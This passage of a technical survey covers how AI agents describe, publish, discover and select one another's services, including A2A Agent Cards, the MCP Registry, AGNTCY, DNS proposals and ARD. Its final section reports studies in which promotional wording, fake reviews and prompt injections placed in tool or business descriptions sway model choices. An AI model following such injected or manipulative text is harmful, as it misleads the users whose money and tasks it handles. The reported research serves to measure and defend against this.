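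Ghumare explains that if no entry matches, the client should fail without sending the task. A client that sends a request anyway, perhaps because its copy of the card is old, gets a `VersionNotSupportedError`. In the specification's example, a client asks for version 0.5 and the error lists the only version the agent supports, 0.3. The client can try again if it implements a listed version. Otherwise the provider has to add an interface for the older version the client uses and turn on compatibility mode in its software. Clients that depend on recent features should not fall back automatically, because they could lose those features without anyone noticing.

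### Do published cards follow the format?

Several fields moved or were renamed between versions 0.3 and 1.0. Google Cloud's documentation of the earlier card gives the old names, and Ghumare lists most of the changes.

| Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| `url`, `preferredTransport` and `additionalInterfaces` | One ordered list, `supportedInterfaces` |
| One `protocolVersion` for the whole card | A `protocolVersion` in each interface |
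| `supportsAuthenticatedExtendedCard` | `extendedAgentCard`, inside `capabilities` |
| `security` | `securityRequirements` |

The location of the card had already changed in July 2025, when `agent.json` became `agent-card.json`.

APIs.io, a catalogue of programming interfaces, has surveyed the agent cards of the providers it lists. Its *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* counted 421 providers with a card by September 2026. Of these, 258 passed all its structural checks, 124 failed at least one serious check, and 36 still had their card at the old location. The page does not account for the other three. It concludes that "most published agent cards are not A2A", although 61% passed by its own count.

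The larger problem is that some of the survey's rules contradict the specification it claims to apply. The survey gives three examples of serious failures. The first is a card with `capabilities` as a list instead of an object, which is an error in both versions. The second is a card that uses `supportedInterfaces` where, according to APIs.io, the specification has `additionalInterfaces`. In fact, v1.0 requires `supportedInterfaces`, and `additionalInterfaces` belongs to 0.3. The third is a card with no `protocolVersion`. If the survey checks for that field at the top of the card, as in 0.3, it will also fail cards that correctly put it in each interface.

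Some of the 124 failing cards may be valid under v1.0, and some of the 258 passing ones may lack the list of interfaces that v1.0 requires. Ten of the first 14 passing cards on the page declare version 0.3. Those 14 list the most skills, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that the survey partly measures how many providers still use the old layout. The finding that 36 cards are at the old location is more reliable, because a v1.0 client won't look there.

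Other checkers apply different rules. *Implement A2A Agent Card*, a guide for website owners, requires `supportedInterfaces`, so a provider could fix its card for one checker and fail the other. Companies that build on the protocol also differ in how they implement the card. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed version, used in one Google Cloud product, that omits the compulsory `capabilities` and default modes. Vectara, which sells an agent platform, says in its documentation, *A2A Protocol*, that it puts the v1 card at a separate path, where a client that tries only the standard location will miss it.

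### What a valid description leaves out

Suppose the helmets are worth £10,000 and the duty rate is 4%. The schema of `get_duty_rate` requires a number called `rate`, and both 4 and 0.04 satisfy it. If the server returns 0.04 and the client reads it as a percentage, the importer sets aside £4 instead of £400, even though every message is valid. A better description of the field would prevent the mistake, but the format doesn't require the provider to write one.

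The schema has a similar gap for preconditions. It can require a tariff code to have ten characters, but it can't require that the code be the right one for helmets or that the importer have the proof of origin needed for a reduced rate.

Two services could have identical inputs and outputs but different side effects. One might only calculate the duty, while the other also files a customs declaration. MCP's hints let a provider mark the first as read-only, but the core fields of an Agent Card have no equivalent.

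Neither a tool definition nor an Agent Card has a standard field for price, so providers write it into the description. One agent in the APIs.io survey advertises calls "from $0.001". A language model can read that, but a program that enforces a spending limit has to extract the figure from a sentence and may miss other charges. Ghumare notes that separate protocols handle payment.

The specification also leaves out accuracy and liability. It describes listed skills as things that the agent "is likely to succeed at", but has no field for an error rate, the date of the underlying data, or who pays if a wrong rate leads to a fine. Even the `provider` field is optional, so the customs card above is valid without naming the company behind it.

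These omissions matter more for A2A because its listed skills have little structure. A listed skill consists of a name, a description, tags and examples, with no formal semantics, as Ghumare points out. Two agents can both use the tag "customs" even though one calculates duty and the other books inspections. To match a task to an agent, the client has to use a language model or a table that its developers wrote.

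### Richer contracts and the case for plain language

Some formats add structure to the description. *Open Agentic Schema Framework* describes OASF, a format developed by AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco started. OASF labels agents with skills and subject areas from a shared list and lets providers add modules with further data. AGNTCY's directory server rejects labels that are not in the schema, so providers of unusual services may have to choose an approximate category. AgentFacts, from the NANDA project at MIT, is a signed description that can also include other parties' statements about an agent, such as audit results and measured availability.

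Richer contracts are older than language models. OWL-S, a vocabulary submitted to the web standards body W3C in 2004, let providers state a service's preconditions and effects in a form that software could reason about. Few commercial services adopted it, probably because someone had to write these statements, and providers and users had to share the same terms.

The changes under discussion for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are more modest. An interest group formed after six separate proposals to change the tool annotations, and it is considering whether these hints should also apply to individual calls and results. This would help with a tool that reads or deletes files depending on its inputs, because any single fixed hint is sometimes wrong for it.

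A2A allows extensions, and a card can mark one as required. The agent must then return an error to any client that has not declared support for it. Customs brokers could agree on an extension for the price of a query and the date of the tariff data. It would be useful only to clients that had implemented it, so a separate extension for every industry would bring back some of the integration work the protocol was meant to remove.

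Macaroon Network, a marketplace in the APIs.io survey, includes a test with each listing, and the buyer pays only if the test passes, according to its card. This deals with accuracy more directly than a promise does, as long as the result is easier to check than to produce. A buyer can quickly check that a file has the right format, but to check a duty rate it needs another source it trusts, and then it may not need the service.

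The repair experiment in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* gives some support for stating conditions explicitly. But it tested maintenance, so it does not show that richer contracts help agents choose or use a stranger's service.

The opposing view is that capable models make most of this unnecessary. A model can understand "UK imports only, updated every night, rates in per cent" without a shared vocabulary, and the provider can write that sentence today. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance relies on this ability. If a tool keeps data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, the guidance advises the provider to state in the description how long the data will last, so that the model can take it into account. Extra detail may also make a description less useful, as it seemed to do for the longest skill packages in SkillsBench.

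This argument is convincing for meaning and most preconditions, because the reader is a language model and the possible conditions vary too widely for a fixed set of fields. It is weaker where ordinary software has to enforce a limit. A spending cap or a rule against destructive calls should not depend on how a model interprets a sentence, especially since the same description can contain a prompt injection. Compulsory fields also make omissions easier to catch. An agent may not notice that a paragraph leaves out the price, but a client can automatically reject a contract with an empty price field.

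## How capabilities are listed and looked up

How an agent can look up a description depends on what it already knows. If the importer's agent knows the customs broker's domain name, it can ask that domain for an Agent Card. If it knows only that it needs a duty rate, it has to search records collected from many providers. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) was written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It compares 15 approaches across five situations, from tools bundled with an application to a search of the whole internet, and finds none that covers all five.

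### A file on the provider's own domain

A2A's basic method needs no registry. The broker puts its Agent Card at the standard path on its web server. The importer's agent gets the broker's domain from a contract or an email and downloads the card. The site's security certificate confirms that the file came from that domain. The broker can correct or withdraw the card by changing the file.

An agent cannot use this method to find an unknown supplier, because it must already know the supplier's domain. The broker also has no standard way to notify agents that downloaded an earlier version of the card. If the broker lets the domain lapse, whoever buys it next controls the file.

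A single path per host is awkward for a company that runs several agents. According to Jimenez and colleagues, A2A now also allows a list that links to each agent's card, published at `/.well-known/api-catalog`, an existing web standard. Other projects have chosen other paths. People have applied to reserve `agents.json`, `ai.txt` and `/.well-known/ai` without writing a real specification for any of them. A client that wants to find everything a domain offers may have to try several addresses.

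The core of MCP has no method for finding servers. A client connects to the servers that somebody has added to its configuration.

### The official MCP Registry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry gives clients and their makers a common source of server addresses. It stores only descriptions of the servers, not their code. According to its launch announcement, the registry began in February 2025, when the protocol's creators asked the teams behind PulseMCP, a server directory, and Goose, an agent, to help build it. It opened as a preview that September.

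A server gets from its provider to the importer's agent as follows.

1. The provider chooses a name such as `com.example/duty` or `io.github.username/duty`. The part before the slash is the namespace, which ties the name to a domain or a GitHub account.
2. The provider proves that it controls the namespace by logging in to GitHub, adding a DNS record or placing a file on the domain.
3. If the server is a package, the provider puts the server's name inside it. Lebedel, in *The MCP Registry*, a publishing guide from the software company StackOne, explains that this is a line in the README for a Python package and a label for a Docker image.
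4. The provider uploads `server.json`. The registry checks its format and the proofs of ownership, then stores the record.
5. Marketplaces and other catalogues, known as subregistries or aggregators, copy new and changed records, typically once an hour. Each decides which servers to show and whether to add ratings or security scans.
6. The importer's client searches one of these catalogues and installs the server or connects to it.

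Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* recommends that applications that run agents not query the official registry directly. The official registry excludes private servers, so a company that wants to list internal tools has to run its own registry. The company's registry can use the same interface as the official one, so existing clients can read it.

The official records are a poor basis for a search by capability. Lebedel notes that descriptions are limited to 100 characters. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 72,606 version records in the registry in August and found no tool definitions, because the format has no field for them. A catalogue that lets agents search for a tool like `get_duty_rate` has to get the definition from the server itself.

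The proof of ownership shows who published a record, but not whether the server is accurate or safe. Lebedel writes that a server named after a company's domain must run at an address on that domain. But according to the documentation cited earlier, the registry does not check who controls a remote server's address, so a client shouldn't rely on this rule.

Anyone can report a listing, and the maintainers can add it to a denylist and remove it from public view. They remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. According to Lebedel, they leave up servers that are merely buggy, insecure or similar to others. Removal changes the record's status to "deleted" but leaves the description readable. Model Context Protocol recommends that aggregators keep their copies of the status up to date. If an aggregator does not, its users can still find and install a server that the maintainers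 removed.

### How many servers the registry lists, and how many work

Lebedel counted just over 23,700 servers through the registry's public interface on 20 August 2026. This agrees with Afsar's counts in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), which rose from 16,548 on 14 July to 24,135 on 22 August, or by about 195 a day. At that rate, the registry would have reached the 21,643 servers given in *Same Name, Different Server* around 9 August.

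*Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the registry had 49,562 latest-version records by 24 October. If the counts are comparable, the registry had doubled in nine weeks, adding about 400 servers a day. The October figure may include withdrawn entries, so growth could have been somewhat slower.

The registry was still in preview in August, with no guarantee that its data would survive. Its maintainers aim for 99.9% uptime, but Model Context Protocol's April 2026 charter gave no date for a full release of the interface.

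Other directories are also large. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collected 45,340 entries from Baidu's MCP World, 30,136 from MCP Market and 17,858 from MCP.so. The same server may appear in several directories, so these figures can't be added to get a total. *Ads for Agents* (2026) excluded 23 directories when searching for places that list servers, because they duplicated others.

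Many listed servers don't work. Afsar randomly chose 400 servers that come from npm and run on the user's machine, and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs. Only 195, or 48.8%, started and completed the opening exchange. Another 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two had no available package. Some failures may have been temporary, so 48.8% is a minimum. In a small hand-picked set of well-known servers, 66.7% worked, which suggests that studies of popular servers overestimate how many servers work overall.

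Remote servers can become unreachable after a client or catalogue has copied their address. Wang and colleagues contacted a random sample of 1,000 servers in October and again a month later. The number they could not reach rose from 40 to 119. Another 275 refused access without credentials in November. Of the 549 that revealed which versions of MCP they supported, 400 responded only to the opening exchange that the July 2026 revision had removed. A client that supports only the new version cannot use those servers. The registry's rules allow the removal of servers that do not work, but Lebedel notes that the registry does not connect to remote servers to test them.

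### AGNTCY's distributed directory

AGNTCY, the project behind the OASF description format, spreads its directory across many computers that different organisations can run. The difficulty is finding the computer that has a given record without querying all of them.

The directory solves this with hashes. A hash function turns any file into a number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same number, and changing even one character gives an unrelated one. The hash of a record, called its content identifier, is the record's key. A distributed hash table divides the keys among the computers so that each is responsible for a small share.

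Kademlia, the design AGNTCY uses, also gives each computer a number from the same range as the keys. Each computer knows only a few others, chosen so that it can always pass a request closer to the key. Suppose a million records sit on a million computers, one on each, and the key begins with the binary digits 1011. The client asks a computer whose number begins with 1. That computer refers it to one beginning with 10, which refers it to one beginning with 101, and so on. Each step halves the number of computers that could hold the record. With *N* computers, about *N*/2^*k* remain after *k* steps, so the client needs about

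*k* = log₂ *N*

steps to find the right one. For a million computers this is 19.9, or about 20. Kademlia usually needs fewer, because each computer stores several contacts at each distance. The number of steps depends on the number of computers, so finding one of a million records spread over 1,000 computers would take only about ten.

This procedure works only with an exact key. A question such as "Who can compute duty?" is not a key, and its hash would be unrelated to that of any record. Hashing ignores meaning, so even "import duty" and "customs duty" have unrelated hashes. A hash table therefore cannot be used to search for relevant records, although it can find one record among millions by its key.

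*Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello and Polic, 2026) avoids this problem by using shared skill labels as additional keys. Publication and lookup then work as follows.

1. The broker writes a record with labels from OASF's list of skills and subject areas.
2. It uploads the record to a directory server, which stores it in the same format as software containers and computes its content identifier.
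3. It signs the record using a login with a provider such as GitHub, Google or Microsoft.
4. The server announces two facts to the hash table: which labels apply to this identifier, and which server has the record.
5. The importer's agent looks up one or more labels and gets a list of identifiers for each. If it needs two labels, it keeps the identifiers that are on both lists.
6. It looks up which servers hold those records, downloads them, recomputes their hashes to detect changes, and checks the signatures.

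In the draft's example, a search for agents that handle both natural language and finance returns two identifiers for each label. One identifier appears in both results, and a second lookup finds two servers that hold its record.

The search succeeds only if the broker and the importer's agent use the same labels. OASF has more than 100 skills in 15 categories, according to Jimenez and colleagues, but if none is specifically for customs duty, the agent must look under a broader label such as finance. It may then have to download many records and read them itself. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* that the hash table only finds candidates and that detailed filtering happens on the agent's side.

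Muscariello and Polic also acknowledge that fetching records on demand is slow and that attackers could overload servers with requests for agents that don't exist. Keeping extra copies helps, but administrators have to decide which records to copy. The copies also make records difficult to remove. Operators can control what their own servers hold, but the draft has no procedure for withdrawing a record from every server.

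Cisco's research group runs a working instance of AGNTCY's directory, which Jimenez and colleagues call the most complete federated directory they surveyed. They also note that other discovery systems have not adopted OASF, the format the directory uses for its records. Records can include MCP and A2A descriptions, but someone has to convert them to OASF first.

### NANDA's index

NANDA, the MIT project behind AgentFacts, keeps its index small by storing each agent's full description outside it. The provider publishes the description as an AgentFacts file and registers the agent's name in the index with a short signed pointer to the file. A client looks up the name, follows the pointer, checks the signatures on the file and connects to the agent.

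Singh and colleagues describe "dual-path" discovery, which protects the client's privacy by letting it fetch the facts from either the provider's own address or another host. The importer's agent can use the other host to read about a broker without revealing its interest to that broker.

A lookup by name fails if the index is offline or the pointer is out of date. An agent that has no name to look up needs a separate search service that has already read many AgentFacts files. The signed statements from other parties help only if the client has reason to trust the signers. Singh's co-authors include people from MIT and Cisco, where NANDA and AGNTCY's directory were developed, so their comparison of registries is not independent of the designs it covers.

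### Company directories

A company's directory can be much stricter than a public one because administrators decide who gets in. Singh and colleagues describe Microsoft Entra Agent ID as a managed directory that combines agents' identities with access rules and controls over their lifetime. In a large importing company, a developer might register the duty agent and an administrator might set which records it can read. The company's other agents can then find it and use it within those rules. When the company retires the duty agent, the administrator disables its identity.

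The directory can control only registered agents. An employee who runs an unregistered agent bypasses the directory, and a new supplier's agent won't appear in it until somebody adds it. An outage can also be more serious than in a public catalogue, since agents may need the same service to log in.

Google's Agent Registry covers agents, skills and MCP servers. According to Google, it offers search, assigns unique names, restricts which outside services the company's agents can contact, and pins tools to approved versions. In June 2026 Google promised to connect it to outside registries within months.

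Mobile networks may eventually offer similar directories. 3GPP, which develops mobile network standards, is studying how a network could help an agent on one phone find an agent on another. It aims to finish these studies in 2027.

### DNS and the IETF drafts

Computers already use the Domain Name System (DNS) to find domains. Several proposals extend it to agents, so a provider can publish an agent's address without running a new registry.

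In the simplest, Agent Identity and Discovery (AID), the broker publishes a short text record at `_agent.duty.example` with its agent's address, the protocol the agent uses and, optionally, a public key. The importer's agent looks up that name in DNS, gets the record and connects. Jimenez and colleagues also describe DNS-AID, which uses names under `_agents` and a more structured type of record, and DN-ANR, which only turns an agent's name into an address. AgentDNS proposed a new root system with search by capability, but its draft has expired.

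AID, DNS-AID and DN-ANR all require the client to know the domain already. Computers keep copies of DNS answers for a time set by the domain's owner, so a client may use an old address after the broker has moved its agent. Without DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS, an attacker may be able to forge an answer. A client that looks under `_agent` will miss a provider that publishes under `_agents`.

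In October 2026 the IETF chartered a working group called Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN) to develop a common method for discovering agents. Its charter (IETF, *Discovery of Agents With Names*, 2026) covers discovery within a local network, within an organisation, and between parties that already trust each other. It excludes searching the wider internet, catalogues of capabilities, ranking, and managing agents' identities.

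Some participants found this too modest. According to notes of a July meeting published by IETF (2026), the security engineer Eric Rescorla objected that the group would solve an easy problem that suits DNS but "have no plan to solve anything difficult". The objection is fair for an importer that needs a duty service it doesn't already know of. But the narrow scope lets organisations agree on how to publish an address without first agreeing on how to rank every agent in the world. The charter also allows a lookup to return a catalogue, which could then handle the search.

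Two other IETF drafts, the Agent Registration and Discovery Protocol and Jaime Jimenez's Agent Directory, propose directories whose entries expire unless the provider renews them. In the first, providers prove control of their agents with signatures, and directories share entries with other directories they trust. Expiry would remove many of the dead entries that Afsar found in the MCP Registry, although a provider could keep renewing the entry for a broken service.

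Zhang, Yao and colleagues, most of them at the body that manages China's internet domain names, propose a system that keeps the hierarchy of DNS but adds capability search (*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, 2026). A root approves registries, registries accept agents, and resolvers copy the registries' records and search them. An agent from `abc.com` might get the name `abc.com.atiagent.cn`, which also identifies its registry. The prototype averaged 25 milliseconds per search and handled more than 29,000 searches a second, but these figures do not show whether the results suited the task. The root can also exclude a malicious registry, which gives the root's operator considerable power over everyone listed there.

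### Agentic Resource Discovery

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) applies the approach of web search engines to agents. Providers publish descriptions on their own domains, and independent registries collect them and answer search queries. Google announced ARD in June 2026, and version 0.91, dated 26 August, is still a proposal. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) argues that users cannot install every agent in advance, and that putting every description into a model's input does not scale. A separate search service can use more information about each candidate without filling the model's input.

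1. The broker writes a catalogue file, `ai-catalog.json`, with an entry for its duty agent. The entry gives the agent's name, type and address, and may include typical questions that it can answer.
2. The broker puts the file at a standard path on its domain, or uses a DNS record to point to it. API Evangelist explains that each entry's identifier contains the provider's domain, so no central body has to assign names.
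3. Registries crawl the web for such files and index the entries. They can also add capabilities from other sources.
4. The importer's agent sends a registry the question "Who can compute UK import duty?", with filters if it wants only A2A agents, for example.
5. The registry returns matching entries with relevance scores from 0 to 100, and may refer the agent to other registries.
6. The agent chooses an entry, checks the publisher's identity, downloads the Agent Card and contacts the broker over A2A.

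A shortened reply, modelled on an example in AGNTCY (2026), could look like this.

```json
{
  "results": [
    {
      "displayName": "Customs Duty Agent",
      "type": "application/a2a-agent-card+json",
      "url": "https://duty.example/.well-known/agent-card.json",
      "score": 91
    }
  ],
  "referrals": [
    {
      "type": "application/ai-registry+json",
      "url": "https://registry.trade.example/search"
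    }
  ]
}
```

The `referrals` field lets the client continue at another registry, here one that might specialise in trade. A registry can instead query others itself and merge their answers. Either way, scores from different registries may not be comparable, because each registry can rank entries in its own way.

The search covers only what registries have indexed, so a new catalogue stays invisible until a crawler finds it. An index may also still list an agent after the provider has removed it. Identities can be hard to check too. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* warns that a signature proves little if someone who can alter the catalogue can also alter the address where clients get the key. An attacker who takes over the broker's website could then replace both.

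Version 0.91 also lets providers add terms from other vocabularies to an entry, and registries that recognise a term can use it in searches.

ARD needs registries that implement search. API Evangelist's *ARD Registry API* describes the search request as the only required part of the interface. In June, AGNTCY described its directory as a reference implementation of ARD but listed the search request as a planned feature. At the time, its ARD interface could list agents, but search was available only through a separate MCP server.

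### The designs side by side

| Design | Who may list | Who can remove | What it checks | Search by capability | If the operator fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File on own domain | Anyone with a domain | The domain's owner | Control of the domain | No | That provider's description is unavailable |
| MCP Registry | Anyone with a public server and a verified domain or GitHub account | The publisher and the maintainers; aggregators for their own lists | Ownership of the name and, for most packages, a matching marker | Poor in the official records; aggregators can add it | New listings stop, but aggregators still have copies |
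| AGNTCY directory | Publishers that a directory server accepts | Each operator, on its own server | That the record is unchanged, and who signed it | Yes, through shared labels | Other servers with copies continue |
| NANDA index | Providers that register a name | The provider or the index operator | Signatures on the pointer and the facts | Needs a separate search service | New lookups fail, but saved addresses may work |
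| Company directory | Staff with permission | Administrators | Company identity and access rights | Depends on the product | Lookups stop, and logins may stop too |
| DNS records | Anyone with a domain | The domain's owner | The DNS answer, if the domain uses DNSSEC | No, in the active proposals | Saved answers work until they expire |
| ARD | Anyone with a domain | The publisher at the source; each registry in its own index | That the publisher's identity matches the domain | Yes | Other registries can index the same catalogues |

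### Central, federated or distributed

Supporters of a central registry want one place where providers publish listings that others can copy. The Model Context Protocol project calls the MCP Registry a "primary source of truth" on which other registries can build. Lebedel recalls that before it existed, each community directory had its own submission form, and the data varied between directories. A central registry also gives users one place to report malware. Its supporters still want multiple marketplaces, which they expect to choose and rank servers for their own users.

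Advocates of federation reply that capabilities belong to many organisations, which should keep control of their own descriptions. Google argues that existing registries are fragmented and that the agent ecosystem works best when it is "decentralized and open". On this view, anyone should be able to publish on their own domain and run a search service, as on the web. *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery*, published on dri.es, gives a practical reason. An agent that has never heard of a site won't look for its catalogue, but a registry that has crawled the site can still send the agent there.

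The case for a fully distributed directory is that no single operator should be able to cut off access to everyone's records. Muscariello and Polic point out that any server can supply a record and any client can check that nobody has altered it. AGNTCY adds that federation is easy to specify but hard to build, because each query has to reach the right registry. AGNTCY presents its hash table as the routing system that ARD leaves to others.

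Control and survival are stronger reasons than size for distributing the records. The operator of a central registry can refuse a legitimate provider or close the service, as IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed their public UDDI registries in 2006. Size alone does not justify distribution. If each of the MCP Registry's 49,562 records took up 2,000 bytes, they would total about 100 megabytes, small enough to fit on a phone. The prototype by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that an ordinary hierarchy can answer a large volume of searches.

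The MCP Registry reduces the second risk by letting others copy its data. Its code and interface are also open source, so another organisation could start a replacement, though it would have to persuade providers and aggregators to move. Full distribution protects better against a single operator, but it makes malicious records harder to withdraw and does little to help an agent search by meaning. Federation seems better for finding strangers' services because competing search services can use the same published descriptions. That advantage would shrink if most agents used the same search service, because its ranking would then decide which providers they found.

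In principle, agents can combine the designs. The importer's agent could use DNS to find an ARD registry, search there for a duty service, and get an entry that the registry had copied from the MCP Registry. But Jimenez and colleagues found no standard for making the designs work together, and no common way for directories built by different groups to exchange entries.

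## How an agent chooses among the candidates

Whichever directory the importer's agent searches, it may find dozens of services that promise a duty rate. It cannot put every description in the catalogue before its model and ask for the best one. The MCP Registry listed about 23,700 servers in August 2026. At an assumed 200 tokens per description, they would take up

23,700 × 200 = 4,740,000 tokens,

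or about 4.7 million, for every task. Even this is too low if the model has to compare tools rather than servers. The 195 servers that Afsar managed to start offered 2,766 tools, about 14 each. If the rest of the registry were similar, its tool definitions would come to about 67 million tokens.

Much smaller catalogues also cause problems. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three openly available models on tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. Qwen3.8-27B used 26,602 tokens per task when its input included every tool definition. With 2,000 tools, the definitions no longer fit in the input. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) found that searching first and retrieving at most ten tools removes over 99% of the tokens spent on definitions. Designs such as ARD therefore leave most of the narrowing to a search service.

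### From a catalogue to one agent

The usual process has five steps.

1. Filter: ordinary software removes candidates that fail a fixed requirement, such as a protocol version that the client supports. This works only for requirements that descriptions state in separate fields.
2. Retrieve: a fast search scores the remaining candidates and keeps a few dozen. A keyword search looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. An embedding search compares meanings.
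3. Rerank: a slower model reads the request together with each description on the shortlist and puts the candidates in order.
4. Choose: the agent's own language model reads the top few descriptions and picks one.
5. Check: the agent looks at the result, for instance to see whether the duty rate is plausible, and tries another candidate if it isn't. The number of retries needs a limit. In Rai's experiments, an unlimited fallback made a system with preselected tools 14 times slower at 2,000 tools.

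Later steps cannot recover a candidate that an earlier step dropped. If retrieval finds the right candidate in 70% of tasks, and the later steps pick it in 80% of those, the agent chooses correctly in 56% of tasks. Perfecting the later steps would raise this only to 70%.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings *q* and *a* agree:

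cos(*q*, *a*) = (*q* · *a*) / (|*q*| |*a*|).

Here *q* · *a* is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in each list, and |*q*| and |*a*| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the request "What UK import duty will I owe on 500 bicycle helmets?" has the embedding (4, 1), and the search compares it with the embeddings of three agents.

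| Agent | Description | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Duty Finder | Calculates import duty on any product entering the EU | (5, 1) | 0.999 |
| Customs Duty Agent | Classifies goods and calculates UK import duty | (3, 2) | 0.942 |
| Port Booker | Books customs inspections for arriving goods | (1, 4) | 0.471 |

For the Customs Duty Agent, the calculation is (4 × 3 + 1 × 2) / (√17 × √13) = 14 / 14.87 = 0.942. The EU agent ranks first even though it cannot do the job, because the embedding reflects the general topic more than the one word that matters. A reranker that processes the request together with each description should detect the mismatch and swap the top two. A filter could have removed the EU agent at the start, but an Agent Card has no standard field for the countries an agent covers.

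Researchers often measure such searches by recall at *k*, the share of suitable candidates that appear among the first *k* results, averaged over all tasks. In the example, recall at 1 is 0 and recall at 2 is 1. If the importer also needed to book an inspection, two of the agents would be suitable, and recall at 2 would be one half.

### How well the search works

A single embedding also represents an agent poorly when the agent can do many different things. *GRAIL* (Xu, 2026) shows this with a short calculation. Suppose an agent has *m* unrelated skills, each with an embedding of length 1, and the registry stores only their average. A request that matches one skill perfectly then has a dot product of 1/*m* with the average. Cosine similarity corrects for the shorter length of the average, so it falls more slowly, to 1/√*m*. For a broker's agent with four unrelated skills, the scores are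 0.25 and 0.5. GRAIL keeps a separate embedding for each of the agent's usage examples and takes the highest similarity, so a perfect match scores 1 however many other skills the agent has.

To test this, Xu generated 9,240 fictional agents in 154 industries and three queries for each agent. A search succeeded if it returned the agent the query was written for.

| Method | Recall at 1 | Recall at 10 | Time per search |
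|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding per agent | 43.9% | 76.8% | 0.01 seconds |
| Large language model picks from the list | 36.8% | 79.0% | 31 seconds |
| GRAIL | 71.5% | 91.5% | 0.39 seconds |

GRAIL also uses a small language model to predict which tags fit the request. This takes 94% of the search time and adds only 0.3 points to recall at 1, so nearly all the gain comes from matching individual examples. A registry could match requests against the examples that providers already put in Agent Cards. The gain may be smaller with those examples, because Xu generated the usage examples and the test queries in the same process, so they may resemble each other more than real ones do. Xu also never ran the agents, so the scores don't show whether the agents could do what was described.

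Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentSearchBench*. They collected 9,759 agents from public platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store, ran 20 candidates on each of 2,952 concrete tasks, and had a language model grade the results. With the best search method, only 37.5% of the first five agents returned could do the task. On 259 vaguer goals, the best figure was 23.1%. These numbers may be somewhat low, since a search presumably got no credit for finding a capable agent that the researchers had not run. Most methods improved when the search could also use examples from the agents' documentation, which supports Xu's approach.

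Letting a capable agent search repeatedly can work better than running a single query. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, hid the human-written packages from SkillsBench among about 34,000 others and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A single embedding search gave a recall at 5 of 47.0%. When the agent could write several queries and inspect the results, recall rose to 65.5% with combined keyword and embedding search, but was only 26.6% with keyword search alone.

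Finding the right package was still not enough. Opus 4.6 passed 55.4% of the tasks when the researchers told it to load all the right packages, 51.2% when it could decide for itself, and 43.5% when they added irrelevant ones. When it had to search the whole collection, it passed 40.1%, compared with 35.4% without any packages. Having to search and choose therefore removed about three quarters of the possible gain. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.6, so the exact figures are out of date. *SkillRet* (2026), a larger test with 4,392 queries, also found that even the strongest ready-made search method had limited success.

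Retrieval gets harder as the catalogue grows. Rai added unrelated tools from a public catalogue to the simulated company's 42 tools. The initial search's recall fell from 0.65 with 200 tools to 0.44 with 2,000. Rai also tested a small model that selects tools before the agent sees them. On 238 tasks with the original tools, the model had no statistically significant benefit for agents that could already search for tools and call them from a script.

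A longer shortlist is more likely to include the right tool. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, which tested time and weather requests among others, the correct tool ranked first for only 65% of these requests but was always in the top three. However, more candidates can make the final choice worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options and found that most models favoured those near the front of the list. Reversing the numbers on the options made little difference, so the models were responding to position rather than to low numbers.

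### When wording and position decide

In several experiments, researchers have given a model two tools that do the same thing and varied only their descriptions or order. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, added a sentence to one tool's description saying that it was the most effective and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the unedited one in 10.5%. Further additions, such as a usage example and a claim of 100,000 users, raised the ratio to 12 to 1. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Reasoning did not necessarily help, since assertive wording affected o4-mini, a reasoning model, more than any of the other nine models tested.

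*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers ordered meals or building work from agents for 300 businesses. An order had value only if it met all of a customer's requirements, and the customer's gain was that value minus the price. Every model strongly preferred the first offer it received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases. This gives businesses a reason to compete on speed instead of price or quality, and the customer loses whenever an agent takes the first offer and a better one arrives later.

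Some businesses in the simulation advertised fake awards or invented reviews, made alarming claims about their rivals, or put prompt injections in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models paid the manipulative businesses more, and often sent all their payments to those that used prompt injections. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

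Newer models have replaced all of these, so the 2025 figures don't describe current models. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) repeated the two-tool experiment with GPT-5.4 mini and nano, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Combining four kinds of uncheckable praise, such as calling a tool "world-class", raised the tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. When the listings were identical, the models chose the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. In a less strictly controlled study of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, all preferred the listing with more sales language. Claude was the least affected, and it favoured the second position.

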